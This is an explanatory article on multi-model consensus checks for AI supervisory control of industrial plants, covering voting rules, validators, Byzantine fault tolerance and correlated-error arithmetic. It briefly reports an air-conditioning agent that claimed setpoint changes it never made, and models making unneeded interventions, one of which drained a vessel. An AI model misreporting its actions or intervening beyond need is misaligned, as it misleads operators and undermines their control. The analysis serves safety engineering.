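# Using several independently prompted AI models to reach consensus on industrial control decisions

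## What a multi-model consensus check is

A multi-model consensus check is a safeguard for industrial plants that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make operating decisions. Several AI models receive the same sensor readings, each answers separately, and an action goes ahead only if a set number of them recommend it. The models are usually large language models, which are trained on text and can read a description of a plant's condition and recommend an action. The models asked about one decision are called a panel, and an ordinary program called the voter compares their answers.

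The idea comes from redundant computing. The Space Shuttle flew with four flight computers running in step, and they could vote out any one that disagreed with the rest. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) proposed a similar design for AI, in which isolated models get identical inputs and a command reaches the machine only when enough of them support it. The proposal is conceptual, and few operating plants use such a system.

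Language models can be fluent and wrong. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that without reliable verification before execution, such errors can damage equipment or disrupt production. Asking other models for a second and third opinion is an easy way to verify an action, but its reliability depends on why the models agree. They may agree because the action is safe, or because they share a mistake or were all given the same false number.

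The running example is a decision about a reactor containing a chemical reaction that gives off heat. The reaction speeds up as it warms, and a faster reaction gives off more heat, so a small rise in temperature can lead to a larger one. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 80 °C. It is now at 84 °C and warming by half a degree a minute, the pressure is rising slowly, and coolant is flowing at 70 per cent of the pumps' capacity. Separate protective equipment will stop the process at 95 °C. The reactor will reach that temperature in 22 minutes at the present rate, and probably sooner, because the warming tends to accelerate.

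Three language models receive a reactor's temperature, pressure and coolant-flow readings. Each must pick one of four actions: raise cooling, cut feed, hold (change nothing) or shut down. Raising cooling is the gentle remedy while the pumps have spare capacity. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where cooling is already at its limit, so the temperature target is out of reach and the sensible choice is to reduce throughput. Holding is correct if a passing disturbance caused the temperature rise. Shutting down is correct when no other action will keep the reactor within its limits.

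### Where a language model enters plant control

Plants divide control among layers that work at different speeds. The lowest layer consists of regulatory loops. Each loop continuously measures a quantity, compares it with a setpoint (the target value) and automatically adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. Chemical plants mostly use PID control, which calculates each adjustment from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In the example, one loop controls the coolant flow and another controls the feed rate. A real reactor would normally also have a temperature loop that adjusts the coolant automatically. The example leaves this loop out, so the panel decides how to adjust the coolant.

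Supervisory control sits above the loops and chooses their setpoints. At this level, "raise cooling" means raising the setpoint for coolant flow, and the loop below adjusts the valve. Many plants run optimisation software here, which calculates setpoints from a mathematical model of the process. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) points out that this works only while the process stays within the range engineers designed for. Beyond that range, alarms sound, and human operators have to find the cause and decide what to do. The last layer is the safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that acts when a limit is crossed. It does not look for the best remedy but brings the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is gone, often a shutdown.

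Somebody has to respond when the control loops can't correct a fault and the final trip hasn't yet shut down the plant. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column with eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, then ran 20 fault scenarios. With no operator or AI agent intervening, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. Designers who use language models in plant control usually put them at the supervisory layer, between the loops and the final trip.

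Speed is one reason. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) measured an average of 34 seconds per decision, and a maximum of 73, on a bench rig with two small heaters. The heaters kept running while the model worked, so the readings in its prompt went out of date and it needed more attempts. The rig used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the exact figure is weak evidence of how long current models would take. The example reactor's temperature would drift by about a third of a degree during a delay of that order, which is tolerable, but a loop that must correct a valve many times a second cannot wait that long.

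Identical prompts can also produce different answers, as Du and Chan (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems. They stress that language models have no native stability property. Control engineers can often prove that a conventional loop will settle after a disturbance instead of swinging ever wider, but no comparable proof comes with a language model. Du and Chan recommend placing the model above a fast conventional controller, where it revises goals every few seconds or minutes.

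Experiments mostly support using language models to supervise conventional controllers rather than replace them. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a water-tank study in which direct control by a language model failed to regulate the process, while a model that only adjusted a PID controller improved its normal response. Even as supervisors, language models do not suit every task. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a model wrote setpoints for a simulated column every five minutes. Against disturbances, it accumulated about ten times the error of a conventional predictive controller, though it beat the same controller in some tests that required a move to a new operating target. Rosenthal also describes a design by Nogueira and Skogestad that departs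 from the usual supervisory placement by assigning one language-model agent to each regulatory loop and using fixed priority rules to settle conflicts. It was demonstrated on one ventilation system.

At the supervisory layer, designers can also limit which actions the model may take. Alhazmi's interface offers bounded setpoint changes, pre-engineered protective functions, audited procedures, no action, or an orderly shutdown. It has no command that moves a valve directly. Such a menu also makes voting practical, because the voter can compare commands such as "cut feed" far more easily than paragraphs of advice.

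### What independent prompting means

Independent prompting means that each model receives its query separately and sees no other model's answer. The models' errors can still be correlated, and how much independent prompting helps depends on what differs between the queries.

- The weakest version samples the same model again. This can expose a random slip, but a settled tendency will come back every time. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked models to allow or deny commands to machine controllers, with five calls per case. When the prompt left out the machine's current state, the majority of calls to one small model, Mistral 7B, was "allow" in all 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. On the paired cases, where one command called for opposite answers in two machine states, nearly all the repeats agreed with each other. No answer could have been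 well founded there, yet the votes looked solid.
- The same model with a different prompt removes errors that hang on a particular wording or order of facts. Whatever the model learned wrongly about reactors stays.
- A different model from the same developer may be less different than its name suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a pair of Meta models that, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. One of them appears to be a vision model built on a close relative of the other. Across 349 models, a shared developer went with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors.
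- A model from a different developer brings different training and engineering, but no guarantee. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite evidence that models from different leading laboratories choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors* adds an awkward finding for anyone who plans to buy the best model from each of three firms: more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.
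- Different input data means that at least one model works from another sensor, or from a quantity calculated by another route. For the reactor, one model might receive a second thermometer, or an estimate of the heat released based on how much the coolant warms on its way through.

These protect against different errors, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Giving the models different data protects against a false reading, which changing the developer cannot do. But two copies of one model with separate thermometers still share every gap in their knowledge of chemistry. Taukoor and colleagues prove that if two situations look identical in the prompt but call for opposite decisions, any fixed rule that sees only the prompt gets one of them wrong, and guessing at random does no better on average. Adding more models with the same prompt does not remove this limit. Tieman and Markou therefore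 argue for comparing whole configurations (model, instructions, memory, tools and history) before counting an extra reviewer as an extra line of defence.

### Four arrangements that go by the name of consensus

In independent voting, each of the three models answers the reactor question alone, and the voter applies its rule to their answers. This catches errors confined to a minority. If one model misreads the coolant flow as 7 per cent and recommends shutdown, the other two outvote it. The vote does not catch errors shared by the majority, including those caused by a thermometer that misleads all three models. Only this arrangement is a consensus check in the strict sense, because each model makes its recommendation without seeing the others' recommendations.

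Other designs let the models discuss their answers before voting. In the basic scheme of *Consensus Is All You Need* (2025), three models each write an answer with their reasoning, each then receives the other two responses, and a majority vote decides. Suppose two models recommend more cooling, but the third has noticed that the last increase in coolant flow had no effect. A plain vote would discard that observation, whereas discussion lets the other models consider it. They could also adopt a confident mistake, so three matching answers after discussion are weaker evidence than three matching answers before it, because they may all trace back to one model. A variant of the scheme drops the vote and has a randomly chosen model select the final answer, which means one model's poor judgment can override a correct majority.

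With a proposer and a reviewer, one model recommends an action and another accepts or rejects it. The reviewer's job is easier in some ways because it can look for specific errors, such as a setpoint above its limit, a pump that does not exist, or a conclusion that does not follow from the readings. However, it may not consider whether a different action would have been better, and both models fail if they rely on the same false record. During live runs on an air-conditioning plant, *Narrow and Deep* (2026) found that in at least four of 14 runs the agent reported setpoint changes that it had never made. A reviewer relying on those reports would have judged actions against settings the plant did not have. A reviewer may not help even when the data are sound. In the OperAItor simulations, the smallest model caused or failed to prevent 13 plant stops with no validation, 15 with a language model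 as judge, and 7 with fixed programmatic checks.

Role-split systems also have several agents, but each does a different part of the job. The 2025 framework of Vyas and Mercangöz has an agent that monitors the readings, one that proposes an action, a simulation that tests the action, an agent that validates the result and an agent that rewrites the prompt after a rejection. If the attempts run out, control passes to a conservative fallback or a human operator. The validator can catch a proposal that overheats the simulated reactor. But no other agent checks the readings, so if the monitoring agent misclassifies 84 °C as normal, the other components never run. Only one of the five components proposes an action, so calling their joint output a consensus overstates the evidence behind it.

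### Unsafe approval and false rejection

A check can fail by approving an action that breaks a safety limit (an unsafe approval) or by blocking a safe action (a false rejection).

A consensus check can approve an unsafe action. Suppose the reactor's thermometer has drifted and reads 84 °C when the true temperature is 91 °C. All three models recommend a modest increase in cooling, which would have been enough at 84 °C. Because the models agree, the voter releases the recommendation, and the reactor keeps heating past its limit.

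A false rejection can occur even when every sensor works. Suppose one model answers "raise cooling", another "cut feed" and the third "hold", and that either of the first two actions would work but holding would not. Under a two-out-of-three rule, where any two matching answers decide, no answer has enough votes, so the check releases nothing and the old setpoints stay in force. The effect is the same as if the models had agreed to hold.

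A single accuracy figure can hide how often a model allows unsafe commands and how often it denies safe ones. When Taukoor and colleagues tested models without machine state, Mistral 7B allowed all 50 commands and the larger Mistral Small 24B denied them all. Mistral 7B scored 17 and Mistral Small 24B scored 33, only because 33 of the commands were unsafe. Neither model could tell safe commands from unsafe ones, and their ranking would have reversed if the mix had been reversed. Evaluating a consensus check therefore requires a separate rate for each type of failure.

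Rejecting a good correction can lose money and make the plant less safe. In OperAItor's assumed economics, leaving the 20 fault scenarios without intervention lost $399,000 compared with fault-free running. Alhazmi also notes that process-safety incidents concentrate in start-up and shutdown, so a check that blocks a good correction and lets the plant trip moves it into a more dangerous phase of operation. Loosening the check also carries risk. Across four model configurations in Alhazmi's simulations, the models intervened in 42 of 60 episodes that called for no intervention. The programmed validator had passed those actions, and 41 of the 42 episodes ended without harm. In the other, a series of individually acceptable changes drained a vessel and tripped the plant.

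The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether a check is too strict. In the air-conditioning runs, a safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, and 11 of those refusals concerned the chilled-water setpoint. The rules for those runs prohibited changing that setpoint, but the plant's own documented knowledge included advice to adjust it together with the supply-air setpoint, so some of the blocked commands may have been good.

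## How the check works, from sensor reading to executed command

Alhazmi's system, which used one model rather than a panel, started a cycle by calling the model when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals, with a minimum gap between calls and a limit of 12 calls per episode. A panel needs similar limits, or an alarm that repeatedly switches on and off could trigger a second decision before the first has had time to take effect. In the running example, the reactor's high-temperature alarm sounds at 84 °C.

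### From snapshot to command

A program first copies the sensor readings into a snapshot and stamps each one with the time it was measured. If each model fetched its own data, one might work from 84.0 °C and another, a minute later, from 84.5 °C, and nobody could tell afterwards whether a disagreement came from the models' judgments or from the different readings. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of models that reviews changes to cloud-computing systems. A trusted program fetches the system's state in advance and places it, as a read-only file, in each model's isolated workspace. Each vote includes the version number of the state it refers to, so the system can reject votes about an earlier state. A reactor's readings change every second, so a plant would have to reject votes only when a reading has changed by more than a set amount since the snapshot.

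The snapshot has to contain what the decision depends on. Taukoor and colleagues require rules plus the current machine state, from validated sources. Alhazmi replaces the raw readings with a summary of derived quantities: the distance to each limit and the time left before the plant crosses it, the slope of each trend with its margin of error, and a projection of what happens if nothing changes. In scenarios that called for a new product grade, listing the target beside the measurement was not enough, but the model met the target once the summary stated how far off the product was. In a panel, one program would probably write this summary for every model, so a gap in it would weaken all the votes at once.

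Each model then receives the snapshot separately and must answer in a fixed format. Alhazmi's model had to choose one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action from a menu. For a panel it is worth asking for the size of the action and its expected effect as well. Suppose the three models answer like this:

| Model | Diagnosis | Action | Size | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coolant is arriving warmer than usual | Raise cooling | Coolant flow to 76% | Warming stops within 6 minutes |
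| B | Feed is too concentrated | Raise cooling | Coolant flow to 78% | Warming stops within 6 minutes |
| C | Feed is too concentrated | Cut feed | Feed down by 20% | Warming stops within 8 minutes |

A fixed program discards any answer that is late, lacks a unit or names an action outside the menu. He and Yu allow 20 seconds for a reply and two retries if the output is malformed. After a discard, the voter must still require two matching answers from the original three models. If it counted only the remaining answers, two malformed replies would let one model decide alone. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (Singh, Roy and Agrawal, 2026) prevents this with a minimum turnout. Its agents vote on suspected cyberattacks in industrial networks, and a vote counts only if at least 17 of the 25 agents reply.

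The surviving answers still need translating into comparable actions. "Increase coolant flow by 6 points" and "set coolant flow to 76 per cent" are the same command when the flow is at 70 per cent, but a program that compares text would count them as different. deVadoss and Artzt recommend reducing all outputs to a common set of high-level commands before voting. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers a common format for representing and checking proposed industrial actions, though it has so far demonstrated this in only two profiles. A fixed program should translate the answers, because a language model could change a vote by misreading it.

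After the vote, a deterministic validator tests the winning action. Alhazmi's validator checks that the action is on the menu, that its size and rate of change are within limits, and that enough time has passed since the last one. It then simulates the next six hours with the action and compares the result with holding. The simulation does not include the disturbance that caused the alarm, so the validator can veto an action that would trip the simulated plant but cannot confirm that the action will correct the fault. In OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz simulate 30 minutes ahead and prefer a proposal that restores the recovery targets without causing new high-priority alarms. If none does, they accept a partial remedy that improves on taking no action.

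Alhazmi allows the model one revision after a rejection. That works for a single model, but in a panel, a revised action has the support of only the model that revised it, so the panel has to vote again.

If the action passes, a separate program checks that the snapshot is still fresh and writes the new setpoint. In one of Alhazmi's runs, this happened three simulated minutes after the alarm. The last step is to watch the temperature, which Model A predicted would stop rising within six minutes. If it is still rising then, the model's diagnosis is doubtful, and the next snapshot should record that the remedy failed. That record should come from the control system's own log, because the air-conditioning agent described earlier reported setpoint changes it had never made.

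### Agreement on an action

Given the three answers in the table, a unanimity rule releases no command, because model C answered "cut the feed." A two-out-of-three (2oo3) rule releases "raise cooling," which the other two models chose. Unanimity lets any one model block a command, and the voter has to wait for the slowest model. A 2oo3 voter can act as soon as two answers match, even if the third model never replies. The next section calculates how often each rule fails.

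Weighted voting gives some models more influence. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, weight each model by its answer quality and trustworthiness, and require more than two-thirds of the total weight for consensus. With three equally weighted models, two matching answers carry exactly two-thirds, so all three must agree. If model C had 70 per cent of the weight, it could cut the feed on its own. To ensure that at least two models support every action, a designer must cap each model's weight at two-thirds of the total.

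*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that a model's own statement of confidence is a poor basis for weighting its vote, because a faulty agent can misreport it. He and Yu calculate confidence outside the model, partly from its past reliability. Singh and colleagues update each agent's reputation after every vote by multiplying the old score by 0.9 and adding 0.1 if the vote was right. An agent that starts at 0.5 needs ten correct votes in a row to reach 0.83. That may suit a network that faces many attacks. Serious reactor alarms are rare, and somebody has to establish afterwards which model was right, so a panel's weights could rest on very few cases.

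deVadoss and Artzt suggest varying the voting rule by action, with unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. Their car example shows why it also matters which way the vote is wrong. Four of five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the majority keeps the car moving. deVadoss and Artzt present this as the vote correcting a mistake, but if the fifth module is right, the majority has overruled the only correct warning. For the reactor, it would make sense to require all three models to agree before increasing the feed but only two before cutting it, and to let any one of them alert the operator.

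### Agreement on a number

Models A and B both recommend more cooling but give different flows, 76 and 78 per cent. deVadoss and Artzt describe a quick check that compares a digital fingerprint of each output, and such a check would count these as a disagreement. Numbers need a tolerance band, for instance 3 percentage points, within which two answers count as matching. Engineers should set the width according to how large a difference would change the outcome. With a 3-point band and answers of 74, 77 and 80, the middle answer matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. Engineers also have to decide whether the rule counts this as three matching answers or two.

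The voter must still release one number, and averaging is a bad way to choose it. Suppose the three models all propose more cooling, with the coolant pump at 76, 78 and 98 per cent of capacity. The pump vibrates between 80 and 90 per cent, and its own protection stops it if it runs in that range. Each model has accounted for this and proposed a setting outside the range that is high enough to stop the reactor warming. The average is 84 per cent, at which the pump stops and the reactor loses its cooling. If the validator's limits include this range, it will block the command, but the check will then have rejected three good proposals.

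The median of those answers is 78 per cent, which one of the models did propose. The median is also less sensitive to a single extreme value. If the third model had dropped a digit and written 8, the average would be 54 per cent, which would cut coolant flow to an overheating reactor, while the median would be 76. With an even number of answers, however, the usual median is the midpoint of the middle two, which can again be a value that no model proposed.

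*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values and averages the rest. With three answers, dropping the highest and the lowest leaves the median. The method queries each agent repeatedly with slightly altered inputs, so an answer that appears only once in many tries has little effect. A false answer repeated every time would survive the trimming. In the simulation, ten agents in a ring tried to agree on a number between 0 and 1, so it tested convergence, not the safety of a plant action.

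Taking the median of each quantity separately can fail when a proposal has several parts. Suppose one of three models proposes raising the coolant flow, another proposes cutting the feed, and the third proposes lowering the coolant temperature, and any one of these changes would stop the reactor from heating. For each quantity, two of the three models propose no change, so the median is no change. The reactor would then keep heating, which no model recommended. The voter should instead compare whole proposals and release one of them intact.

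### The same action for different reasons

In the table, a majority of the panel (models A and B) recommends more cooling, and a different majority (B and C) diagnoses concentrated feed. If A's diagnosis is right, extra flow makes up for the coolant's higher temperature. If B and C are right, the reaction is producing more heat than it should, and extra coolant uses up spare cooling capacity while the concentrated feed keeps arriving.

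A and B cannot both be right about the main cause, so at least one of them reached "raise cooling" from a false premise, and its vote adds little evidence that the action is correct. Their agreement should count for less than it would if their diagnoses also matched. In one of Alhazmi's cases, on the hardest scenario, a model set to low reasoning effort misdiagnosed the fault as a sticking valve and made repeated setpoint corrections until the plant tripped. The same model at high effort identified an imbalance in the reactants, chose a different protective function and kept the plant running. The validator had passed every action in both runs. Alhazmi treats this single pair of runs as a case study with no statistical weight.

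In the same study, however, a fixed table of rules with the same summary and validator kept the plant within its limits as often as the model did, even though the table identified the cause in only 2 of 15 dangerous episodes. Some remedies, perhaps including more cooling, work for several causes. A reasonable rule is to allow an action with conflicting diagnoses only if it is small and reversible, then watch its effects closely and look for a measurement that distinguishes between the diagnoses. For example, a thermometer on the coolant inlet would test A's diagnosis within seconds.

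### What can follow a disagreement

Holding, or sending no new action, is the easiest response to program, and it is what OperAItor does when no proposal passes validation. It is sensible when the plant is steady or the projection shows the readings staying within their limits until well after the next cycle. It is unsafe on the example reactor, where the temperature rises from 84 to 89 °C during a ten-minute hold even if the warming does not accelerate. The reaction gives off more heat at 89 °C, so cooling that would have been enough at 84 °C may no longer be enough, and the pumps have only 30 per cent of their capacity to spare. If the hold lasts long enough, the reactor has to be shut down.

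Asking again helps mainly when the new prompt contains new information. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, models had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a map of permitted steps, and a checker reported any invalid step. On the largest maps, up to five retries raised GPT-4o's success rate from 80 to 100 per cent. A small Llama model improved only from 25 to 30 per cent and often returned a route it had been told to avoid. These models are old, but a panel that receives the same snapshot again gets even less help than the checker gave them.

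A fresh measurement is often better if it arrives in time. A second temperature reading takes seconds, but a laboratory analysis of the feed could take longer than the time left to act on the reactor.

The plant can also use the most cautious proposal, but engineers must first rank the actions by how cautious they are, which can be difficult. For example, cutting the feed reduces the supply of reactants, but a cold feed also absorbs heat, so cutting it can make the reactor warmer at first.

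The other two responses are to escalate to an operator or go to the safe state. The time available determines how many attempts a plant can make first.

Suppose extra cooling takes six minutes to stop the warming, and the operators want to keep the temperature from exceeding 92 °C, three degrees below the trip point. At half a degree a minute, the reactor will reach 92 °C in 16 minutes. Because the cooling takes six minutes, the command must go out within 10 minutes of the snapshot. If the warming speeds up to an average of 0.8 °C a minute, the reactor will reach 92 °C in 10 minutes, and the command must go out within 4 minutes. The table below allows the models 73 seconds, the slowest decision measured on the two-heater rig. The other figures are assumptions.

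| Step | Allowance | Time since snapshot began |
|---|---|---|
| Take the snapshot and write the summary | 5 s | 5 s |
| Wait for three models, queried in parallel | 73 s | 78 s |
| Check, translate and vote | 1 s | 79 s |
| Simulate the winning action | 30 s | 109 s |
| Recheck the readings and write the setpoint | 5 s | 114 s |

A second full pass would end after 228 seconds, 12 seconds before the shorter deadline, leaving no time for a third. Calling a person only after the first vote fails may also be too late. He and Yu assume that human review of a cloud change takes a median of 12 minutes. At that pace, an operator would answer more than 13 minutes after the snapshot, past both deadlines. A control-room operator who is already watching the alarm may be much faster, which is a reason to alert the operator when the cycle starts. The plant also needs a default action, chosen in advance,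 that takes effect if there is no agreement by the deadline.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

The description so far covers only models that make mistakes, but an attacker could also compromise a model or the computer that runs it. Byzantine fault tolerance is a set of methods for reaching agreement among computers when some of them may behave arbitrarily, such as by falling silent, sending false answers, or sending different answers to different recipients. In the literature, an "honest" participant is simply one that follows the protocol.

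Tolerating f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Up to f participants may never reply, so a group of n must be able to decide from n − f replies. The missing replies may merely be slow, in which case up to f of the replies received could be false. That leaves at least n − 2f correct replies, which must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Tolerating one fault therefore takes at least four participants, and with four, a decision needs three matching votes (2f + 1). Any two groups of three drawn from four share at least two members. At least one of those is non-faulty and will not vote for two conflicting commands, so "raise cooling" and "cut feed" cannot both be approved.

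Many of these protocols have a leader that proposes a command. The participants then compare what they received, which exposes a leader that sent "raise cooling" to some and "cut feed" to others. A panel with a single voter doesn't have this problem, because every model sends its answer to the same program. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) needs only 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f faults, or three for one fault, because it assumes that model errors are not adversarial. deVadoss and Artzt reject protocols that assume participants fail only by stopping, because an AI module can produce actively misleading output. If one well-protected program collects all the answers, two matching models can outvote a third that gives a false answer or none, but the voter becomes a single point of failure. If the designers don't trust any single computer with the vote and spread it over several, they need four computers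 for the same protection.

The classical protocols also assume that honest computers with the same input will produce the same output, but honest language models often produce different outputs and are then likely to reach no decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested language-model agents in an agreement game with some malicious players, and in most of the failures the agents did not reach a decision. If a reactor is drifting, failing to decide has the same effect as holding.

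Most published tests of such systems do not measure whether plant actions are safe. Singh and colleagues used 25 gateway computers and 2,000 emulated devices to measure how accurately and how fast the agents detected attacks. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent with no faulty agents, 95.4 per cent with 30 per cent of them faulty, and 89.2 per cent with 40 per cent faulty, which is beyond the one-third limit. The faulty agents voted at random, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated attackers could do more damage. The agents were small anomaly detectors, not language models, and each judged alerts partly from its own local data. A panel working from one shared snapshot lacks that advantage.

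Luo and colleagues simulated how often a network of language models reached consensus, how long it took and how many requests it could handle. They assumed the trust scores instead of measuring them. In a separate test, four models wrote instructions for avoiding 20 traffic accidents, and 15 volunteers rated the results out of 100. The consensus instructions averaged 92, against 86 to 88 for the individual models. These ratings measure people's preferences, as no vehicle or simulator carried out the instructions. In *Many Minds, One Path*, Yu, Liu and colleagues tested control actions in simulations that include power-grid stabilisation. Their agents vote on proposals, and a trained controller turns the result into actions. They measured stability directly and report rates up to 44 per cent better than the best alternative, but the agents see each other's proposals before voting.

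Byzantine protocols offer no protection when honest participants share a false premise. If the thermometer has drifted and reads seven degrees low, as in the earlier example, four uncompromised models recommend the same small increase in cooling, the protocol confirms that their votes are genuine, and the reactor keeps heating. The protocol has still met its guarantee that honest participants settle on one command. He and Yu make the same point about cloud systems, where a consensus protocol would copy a destructive command to every machine. They add that models with shared training data or prompts can fail together, and deVadoss and Artzt concede that the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than f modules. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) describes the equivalent failure in power grids, where a safety check approves an AI agent's proposed action because both rely on the same corrupted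 data.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models still reached consensus on school-level mathematics problems with up to six malicious members, or 85.7 per cent of the group. This seems to beat the classical limit, probably because a model can work through the arithmetic itself and reject a wrong answer, however many others repeat it. But a model cannot detect by reasoning that a thermometer is seven degrees out if every figure in its prompt is consistent with the false reading.

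## What probability theory says about agreement

### If the errors were independent

The simplest calculation gives each model the same probability p of being wrong and allows only two actions, one right and one wrong. It also assumes that the errors are independent, which means that finding one model wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong. Under a 2oo3 rule, the vote goes wrong when exactly two models are wrong or when all three are. A particular pair is wrong and the third model right with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three are wrong with probability p³. Adding these gives

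P(2oo3 wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each model picks the wrong action with probability p = 0.05, the panel does so with probability 0.00725, or about one case in 138 instead of one in 20. Voting therefore makes errors about seven times rarer. The reduction is larger when the models are more accurate, at 34-fold for p = 0.01 but only 1.4-fold for p = 0.3. At p = 0.5 voting has no effect, and above that it makes errors more common.

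If all three models must agree, a wrong action is issued only when all three are wrong, which has probability p³ = 0.000125, or one case in 8,000. However, the models disagree in 14.25 per cent of cases, and each disagreement causes a deadlock. The majority is right in 95 per cent of these disagreements, so compared with a 2oo3 rule, unanimity blocks 19 correct actions for every wrong one it stops.

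The same arithmetic gives the reliability of a divided vote. Two models are wrong and one right with probability 3p²(1 − p), and two are right and one wrong with probability 3p(1 − p)². When the vote splits two to one, the majority is therefore wrong with probability exactly p, the same as a single model, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. A voter should report the split along with the winning action so that the operator can tell a divided vote from a unanimous one.

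With the four-action menu of the running example, models that are wrong may choose different wrong actions. If their errors fall evenly on the three wrong actions, a 2oo3 voter releases a wrong action in about 0.25 per cent of cases and reaches no decision in another 0.48 per cent. But language models often make the same wrong choice, as the two Meta models described earlier did. The rest of this section uses the two-action formula, which is more cautious.

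### When some cases are harder than others

The independence assumption fails even if no one copies anyone else's work. To make critical software such as flight control more reliable, separate teams can write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied this method in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They define θ(x) as the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on input x. For a panel of language models, x is a plant situation and θ(x) is the share of comparable models that would get it wrong.

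Two programs picked at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that turn up in use gives

P(both wrong) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26 per cent of tosses instead of 25. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither influences the other.

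The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90 per cent of the reactor's cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.01, and 10 per cent are hard, with an error rate of 0.41. The average is still 0.05. Suppose also that the models' errors on any given case are independent.

| | Easy cases (90%) | Hard cases (10%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 1% | 41% | 5% |
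| The 2oo3 vote is wrong | 0.03% | 37% | 3.7% |
| All three models agree | 97% | 27% | 90% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.0001% | 25% | 0.8% |

The vote now fails in 0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.366 ≈ 0.037 of cases, five times as often as the independence formula predicted. Voting therefore reduces the error rate only 1.4-fold instead of sevenfold. Once one model is wrong, the probability that a second is also wrong is 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain why in *Modelling software design diversity*. If you know which case you are looking at, one program's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails, but if you don't, the failure suggests that the case is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

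Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the models erred independently, about one unanimous answer in 6,900 would be wrong. Here about one in 130 is wrong, and almost all of those errors fall on hard cases, where one unanimous answer in four is wrong. An operator who sees three matching recommendations needs to know whether the case is hard, and the vote gives little help with that. A split vote is a warning, since 73 per cent of splits occur on hard cases, but a unanimous vote does not rule out a hard case.

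In a plant, the hard cases are likely to be abnormal situations. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, which is harder to program for than straight and level flight in perfect conditions. The plant equivalent might be a start-up with an unusual feed, or two faults at once. Such cases probably appear less often in the models' training data, and the plant's own engineers may disagree about them.

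The hard cases are also the ones in which a plant would call the panel. If the panel runs only after an alarm, the mix may be very different from nine easy cases to one hard one. With equal numbers of each, a single model is wrong 21 per cent of the time, the 2oo3 vote is wrong 18 per cent of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong about 5.5 per cent of the time. A developer who tested the same models on routine operating data would correctly report an error rate of 5 per cent, but that figure would not apply to this mix of cases.

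Eckhardt and Lee's own example uses much more reliable components. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10 per cent of programs to fail. Five programs and a voter then cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula gives an improvement of more than 100,000-fold. Redundancy still helps, but getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

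A larger panel can also do harm, because it is more likely than a smaller one to fail on any input that more than half of all programs get wrong. If the error rate on the reactor's hard cases were 0.6 instead of 0.41, a 2oo3 vote would be wrong in 65 per cent of them, and a very large panel in nearly all. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which the failure rate falls until there are seven versions and then rises again, because extra versions reduce failures on the moderately hard inputs but increase them on the hardest. At an error rate of 0.41, adding models helps slowly, and a majority vote of 21 models would still be wrong in about a fifth of the hard cases.

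The theory assumes that each version is drawn independently from the population, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as an ideal that real projects may not reach. Language models that learned from much of the same text probably fall short of it, and would then do worse than the table suggests. The result is also an average over all the panels that could have been assembled, so the errors of a particular trio may hardly overlap, or overlap almost completely. In a well-known experiment with 27 programs, some 2oo3 combinations were less reliable than some of the single programs, although the average combination was about ten times more reliable than the average program.

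### The beta factor

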